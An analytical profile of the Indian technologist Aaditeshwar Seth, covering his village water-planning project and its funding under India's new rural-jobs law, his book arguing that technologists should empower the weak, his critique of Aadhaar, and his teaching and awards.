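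The figure of 800 villages measures use in planning, not how many plans the panchayats approved, how many dams were built, or whether wells held more water and farmers earned more afterwards. The team lists "quantifiable impact tracking" among the things it still has to build. The project does not yet meet the group's own standard, since ACT4D wants research to include an evaluation in real-world settings.

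The project is unusually well placed to study the dams' effects because satellite archives go back to before the first pilots. Researchers could compare surface water and dry-season crops before and after construction, both in villages that built dams and in similar villages that did not. They would have to account for rainfall, whose effects can easily hide those of a small dam or be mistaken for them. They would also need household surveys, since satellite images can show a second crop but not who was paid for it.

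Money for construction has become less certain. The project relied on NREGA, also called MGNREGA, the scheme whose late wages Mobile Vaani's callers complained about. On 1 July 2026, a new law replaced it with VB-G RAM G, which guarantees eligible rural households up to 125 days of paid work a year instead of 100. The Pioneer's *VB-G RAM G Act comes into force* (2026) reports that panchayats keep a key role and that water conservation is among the areas of focus, so a village can presumably still ask for a check dam.

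State governments must now cover 40% of the funding, according to The News Minute's *What changes as VB-G RAM G replaces MGNREGA*. Sangeetha G (2026) reports in *VB G RAM G* that their bill will rise fourfold to 353 billion rupees. Even if a village picks a good site and its panchayat agrees, the dam may now have to wait until the state can find its share of the money. Before the launch, a coalition of rural workers' groups asked the government to stop and consult again. It alleged that officials were already cutting back work under the old scheme and that facial-recognition attendance checks were excluding people, according to Nitnaware's *Rural workers’ groups demand halt to VB-GRAMG Act rollout*. Seth made a similar complaint about the old scheme in 2025, saying that failed photo uploads delayed workers' pay.

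## His argument to technologists, his teaching and his honours

In two essays in 2019 and then in a book for engineers, *Technology and (Dis)Empowerment* (2022), Seth argued that the people best placed to use new technology are usually those who already have more money, skill and influence. The landowner who can sway a village council, however good the public map, is one example. Seth writes in the preface that the book "is not a criticism of technology". He objects to technologists who work on better advertising or more addictive products and assume that the world will somehow benefit.

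### Why engineers should take responsibility

Seth's first premise is that technology tends to strengthen people who already hold power. In *Ethical Underpinnings in the Design and Management of ICT Projects* (2019), he traces this to how governments and markets work. Governments like uniform programmes that are easy to supervise. India, for instance, imposed a single blueprint on village internet kiosks, which kept owners from adding services or working around faults, and several kiosks became unsustainable. Markets reward competition even though people start from unequal positions. Microfinance lenders who look only at financial results rarely teach borrowers to use a loan well, so the most skilled borrowers pull further ahead. People who get rich this way can then lobby against rules that would spread the gains.

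This is only a tendency, and Seth himself gives counterexamples, such as farmers who got better prices from traders once they could look up market rates. Technology seems to help the weak most when the other side's advantage is information, and much less when that advantage comes from owning land or holding office.

His second premise is that good design cannot prevent the problem. Seth uses the term "socio-technological interface" for the boundary between the engineering of a technology, including its screens and menus, and the social factors that shape how people use it. Choosing voice over text for people who can't read is an engineering decision, for example, while whether a male volunteer can show the service to women in his village is a matter of the interface. No designer can foresee everything that will happen there, so Seth wants teams to keep watching and correcting a system after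 launch, using the same ethical values that guided its design. He thinks this often fails because one team designs the system and another runs it.

The philosopher David Collingridge described a dilemma that makes this harder. While a technology is young, people know too little about its harms to control it, and by the time they know enough, it is too entrenched to change easily. Seth replies that many of the harms are already familiar from earlier projects, so engineers can anticipate them. That is a fair answer for barriers like illiteracy, but it helps less with harms that nobody has met before. Seth also warns that his examples come from information-sharing platforms and that his argument may not readily apply to other technologies.

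Seth also argues that neither companies nor governments have much reason to do this work. Investors want growth and profit, and any social benefit is incidental. Governments may want technology for surveillance or propaganda, politicians can promise voters quick change, and a new industry gives officials new chances to extract money. He doubts that regulators can keep up, or that competition can discipline companies that are nearly global monopolies.

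This premise is too broad, because a government that wants votes also has a reason to repair a welfare system that turns voters away. Seth cites his group's work on the ties between company boards and the state, but those ties alone do not show that they produced bad technology policy.

Seth argues that technologists must themselves direct their labour towards empowering the weak. In *A Call to Technologists on Technology and (Dis)Empowerment* (ICTworks, 2022), he counts designers, scientists, engineers, project managers and students as technologists. He appeals to their self-interest as well as their conscience. Following Marx, he holds that people have good relations with others when their labour is uncoerced and makes something useful, and that technologists, as workers, want this too.

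Seth's conclusion is harder to accept than his premises. Engineers are paid by the organisations he considers unreliable, and he acknowledges that employers judge them by measures tied to profit. He believes that engineers will see through this "sooner or later", but gives little evidence that most will. Engineers may also misjudge what villagers need. Seth's answer, in *Bringing back the ‘Public’ in Digital Public Goods* (The India Forum, 2022), is that communities, not a small technical elite, should settle the values through public debate. That makes his position more reasonable, but it also makes engineers depend on the democratic institutions whose weakness led him to turn to engineers.

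### Power-based equality

Seth finds the ethical rules about avoiding harm that many technology projects adopt insufficient, because a project can obey them all and still have no worthwhile aim. In his summary of the book, also titled *Technology and (dis)empowerment*, he proposes "power-based equality" as the aim, meaning that technology should help remove the unjust social structures that keep some people under the power of others. He defines power as a lasting ability to influence one's surroundings according to one's will. Equal access to a technology is therefore not enough. Two people who can both file a complaint online are not equal in Seth's sense if officials answer only one of them.

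In the companion essay of 2019, Seth offers a way to check a project against this standard. The team draws a diagram of everyone involved, including any automated system that makes decisions. It notes what each has, such as money, know-how or the right to refuse, what they do for one another, and what rule decides whether each step happens. Then it looks for three warning signs:

- A few people or systems control most of the decisions.
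- The resources that give people power are unevenly spread.
- Nobody can challenge those who decide, for example through an appeal or the press.

The diagram is a good checklist because a team using it has to ask who could stop a bad decision. It is not yet a measurement, because two analysts could draw the same project differently and Seth gives no rule for weighing one change in power against another. For example, a system might reduce a shopkeeper's power over his customers but increase the government's power over both.

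### Aadhaar and the text message

Seth's main test case is Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system. In January 2009 the government set up an authority to run it, and in 2016 gave it a legal basis, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). By 2025 the authority had generated more than 1.4 billion Aadhaar numbers.

The case for Aadhaar seems strong. It gives a poor person with no other papers an identity that is valid across the country. A fingerprint lets people identify themselves without having to read or carry anything. If each person can have only one number, nobody can collect the same benefit twice. The government can also pay money straight into a linked bank account. Rahul Matthan, a technology lawyer whom Iyer (2023) interviewed for *Data Breach Is A Fact Of Life In An Increasingly Digital World*, calls India's digital public goods a commendable achievement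 because each solves one problem and can work with the others. Ashoka University's *Areas of Focus* describes Aadhaar as massively successful, though with "critical gaps in social appropriateness".

Seth is concerned about ration shops that require customers to scan a fingerprint before they can get subsidised grain. If the network is down or the reader fails to recognise a customer, the shopkeeper can send her away or give her the grain as a favour. She has the same right to the food as before, but getting it now depends on the machine working or the shopkeeper being kind. She has no easy way to appeal, and a social worker who might have helped has no formal role in the process. Engineers later proposed offline checks for places with poor connections. Seth thinks these help somewhat but leave the decision with a central system that people cannot easily challenge.

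He prefers the approach of a pilot project in Uttar Pradesh, in northern India, where ration shopkeepers had been claiming that no goods had arrived and then selling them privately. Whenever grain or kerosene reached the local shop, the project sent a text message to everyone entitled to a share, so the whole village knew about the delivery.

Which system is better depends on how the food goes missing. A fingerprint check can catch people who collect rations under false or duplicate identities, which a text message cannot do. If the shopkeeper is stealing, the message exposes him. The fingerprint check makes it harder for him to record a sale to someone who never came, but he can still take a customer's fingerprint and hand over too little. Seth complained in 2019 that nobody had published evidence on how well the biometrics removed duplicates. He also wondered whether the real purpose was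 a national database for security, but this is speculation, since there are more ordinary reasons for not publishing a report.

The text message does little damage when it fails. A villager who misses it or can't read it may hear the news from a neighbour, and she can still collect her grain. If the fingerprint check fails, though, she may go without food. Seth describes this as a choice between two kinds of error. Aadhaar reduces payments to people who don't qualify, but it also turns away some who do. He suspects that officials accept this because they look at the total benefit and treat the failures as isolated. But a fault that affected 1% of Aadhaar holders would affect about 14 million people.

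But Seth is comparing a national system with a pilot, and he doesn't say how much more food the villagers received because of the messages. The two could also work together. In 2022 he suggested using Aadhaar's own digital records to find and help people who were being excluded. His evidence therefore supports giving people another way to prove who they are more than it supports doing without digital identity.

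He also criticises India's digital public goods more broadly. These are software, data and platforms offered to everyone for the public benefit. In *A Governance Framework for Digital Public Infrastructure*, Seth, Vitagliano and colleagues warn that builders may not follow principles such as "privacy by design" and "inclusive design". IT for Change's *Recovering the ‘public’ in India’s Digital Public Infrastructure* (2025) similarly concludes that India's strategy gives too little weight to citizens' well-being. Seth thinks communities might have asked for other things first, such as prompt crop insurance payments, better planning of natural resources, and tools to detect media bias and corporate influence on policy. However, these priorities closely resemble his own research programme.

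### His remedies and what they cost

Seth wants large platforms to be federated, so that each community can run its own section with its own rules and moderators. He praises Reddit for this and criticises Facebook for writing one set of standards for a diverse world. But local control can become control by the local elite, as he knows from the class conflict in one of Mobile Vaani's volunteer clubs. Federation also suits discussion better than welfare, because a person's right to food shouldn't depend on who runs her district.

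He also asks providers to track which groups are missing and to give users a way to complain. But people who can't use a system can't easily complain through it, and tracking them means collecting more data about the poor. Seth notes that powerful people can use transparency to watch and discipline others.

Some people will always need help from another person, so Seth wants offline support to be part of the system. Aadhaar users already get such help informally, which creates security lapses. Formal helpers would be easier to hold to account, but somebody would have to pay them, and they may gain the kind of power over villagers that ration shopkeepers have.

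To make companies do any of this, he suggests giving technologists a say in how the companies are run. German companies already have worker representatives on their boards, and Seth would add social scientists. His precedent is the Lucas Plan of 1976. When Lucas Aerospace, a British components maker, was considering layoffs, its workers looked for socially useful products they could make with the same technology. They visited hospitals and old people's homes, studied the market, and proposed products including vehicles for disabled people and portable life-support systems. Some of the products reached users, but management rejected the plan.

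The Lucas workers showed that engineers can find useful things to make, but they could not get their employer to agree. Board seats might have helped if the workers had enough votes and wanted to use them to support such products. At Lucas, making useful products was also a way to save jobs. Employees of a profitable advertising platform might find that the two aims conflict, and vote to protect their jobs. Board seats would also do little about Aadhaar, which a government authority runs.

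Seth also proposes that technologists use intellectual property rights to limit their inventions to socially good purposes, but employers usually own those rights. He also favours open-source software, but its standard definition rules out restrictions on what people use it for.

Seth admits that work beyond the engineering is expensive, and probably riskier and more error-prone than the engineering itself. Social bonds might finance it, but investors would not know how to price them, because the results are hard to measure and a costlier platform may not do more good. He also considers tax changes and platform cooperatives, which would compete with ordinary companies but be run differently. In his summary of the book, he hopes that cooperatives will buy what they need from the capitalist economy, share it among their members, and eventually need less from outside. Gram Vaani's long dependence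 on grants is a reason for doubt, and Seth writes in the preface that its work has been "incredibly difficult to scale".

### How others have received the book

Independent reviews of the book are hard to find. The publisher prints four warm endorsements, from the academics Andy Dearden, Kentaro Toyama and Rahul Varman and from Ashish Kothari of the environmental group Kalpavriksh.

The endorsements are recommendations rather than reviews, and Seth thanks Dearden in the acknowledgements for suggestions that strengthened the argument. In the foreword, the geographer Tim Unwin praises the book and says that the word "should" appears 178 times in its 220 pages. He recommends that technologists pin the book's 17 questions for them on their office walls.

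In outside research, Ganapathy, Heeks and Iazzolino studied the CoRE Stack's village planning tool during its pilots (*Materialising Equity in Community-Centric AI Tools*, 2026). They conclude that fairer results require builders to put the social problem ahead of the AI and use it with restraint. This agrees with Seth's argument, but the tool comes from his own project, so the study does not test whether other organisations would work this way.

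### His views on AI

In 2019 Seth argued that technical corrections for bias would not be enough to make AI fair. Engineers can adjust a model to treat similar individuals alike or to produce fairer results across groups, but somebody must first choose between these aims. After a system launches, its users still need to know that it can be wrong and to have a way to appeal.

He applied the same reasoning to farming advice based on satellite data. He wrote that farmers should get reliable information for their own decisions, not instructions. He also warned that insurers or traders with privileged access to the data would gain an advantage over farmers. The CoRE Stack's open datasets address the problem of privileged access, though an insurer may still be better at using them than a farmer.

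By June 2025 he saw many good uses for AI, such as translating messages so that more people could use services like Gram Vaani. He told Kannaiah that AI was still poor at judging which information applied in a given situation, and that users had to think critically because its answers could be wrong. This is in tension with his criticism of Aadhaar's designers, whom he faulted for expecting poor people to improve their skills. In 2026 CoRE Stack's *Top-20 Finalists in the AI for ALL challenge* described the project's aim as taking AI to the ground in "people-first ways".

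### Teaching

Seth taught his first course at IIT Delhi, Computer Networks, in 2009–10. One assignment was on molecular communication, which uses molecules instead of electrical or radio signals to carry information. In later years he had students measure the bandwidth of mobile devices and share files between phones over Bluetooth.

His courses have followed his research. He taught a short module on ICTD in 2010–11, media analysis in 2015–16 and data science for development in 2016–17. He taught Ethics in Applied Computer Science in 2019–20, soon after the two essays, and an introduction to ICTD with an environmental focus in 2021–22. He has also kept teaching the introductory computer science course, which was most recently listed for 2024–25.

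Seth wrote the book partly for such students, to persuade them that they "cannot simply outsource their morality" to regulators or markets. He writes in the preface that teachers are failing to make students want to use their skills for society. *AI Ethics Education in India* (Mittal, Parthasarathy and Joshi, 2025) found that researchers had paid little attention to how computing courses teach AI ethics, so it is hard to know how unusual his ethics course was.

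### Personal and group awards

Seth lists five personal awards:

| Year | Award | Awarding body | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Ratan Swaroop Memorial Award | IIT Kanpur | Best all-rounder in the graduating batch |
| 2008 | Knight News Challenge | Knight Foundation | Innovation in delivering news through digital media |
| 2021 | Award for teaching excellence | IIT Delhi | Teaching |
| 2021 | Varshney Award | Systems Society of India | Contributions to systems science, its application and technology |
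| 2022 | Social Impact Award | ACM SIGCHI | Contributions to the profession of computer-human interaction |

SIGCHI (2022), the branch of the Association for Computing Machinery that deals with how people use computers, gave its Social Impact Award jointly to Seth, Liz Gerber and Jennifer Mankoff. Gerber had founded a network of student design projects, and Mankoff works on technology for disabled people. The citation for Seth covers his community media platforms and his argument that technologists should reshape how their workplaces are run. It lists the Knight award among his teams' honours, while Seth lists it as his own.

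Gram Vaani has won several awards. It won the Nasscom Social Innovation Challenge in 2016 for its local media model, and was a finalist for UNESCO's Equals-in-Tech awards in 2018 for work on the digital gender divide. In 2020 it won the World Bank's Mission Billion Challenge for reducing exclusions in digital identity systems, a problem Seth had criticised in Aadhaar a year earlier. It won the Agami Prize in 2022 for using technology to improve social justice.
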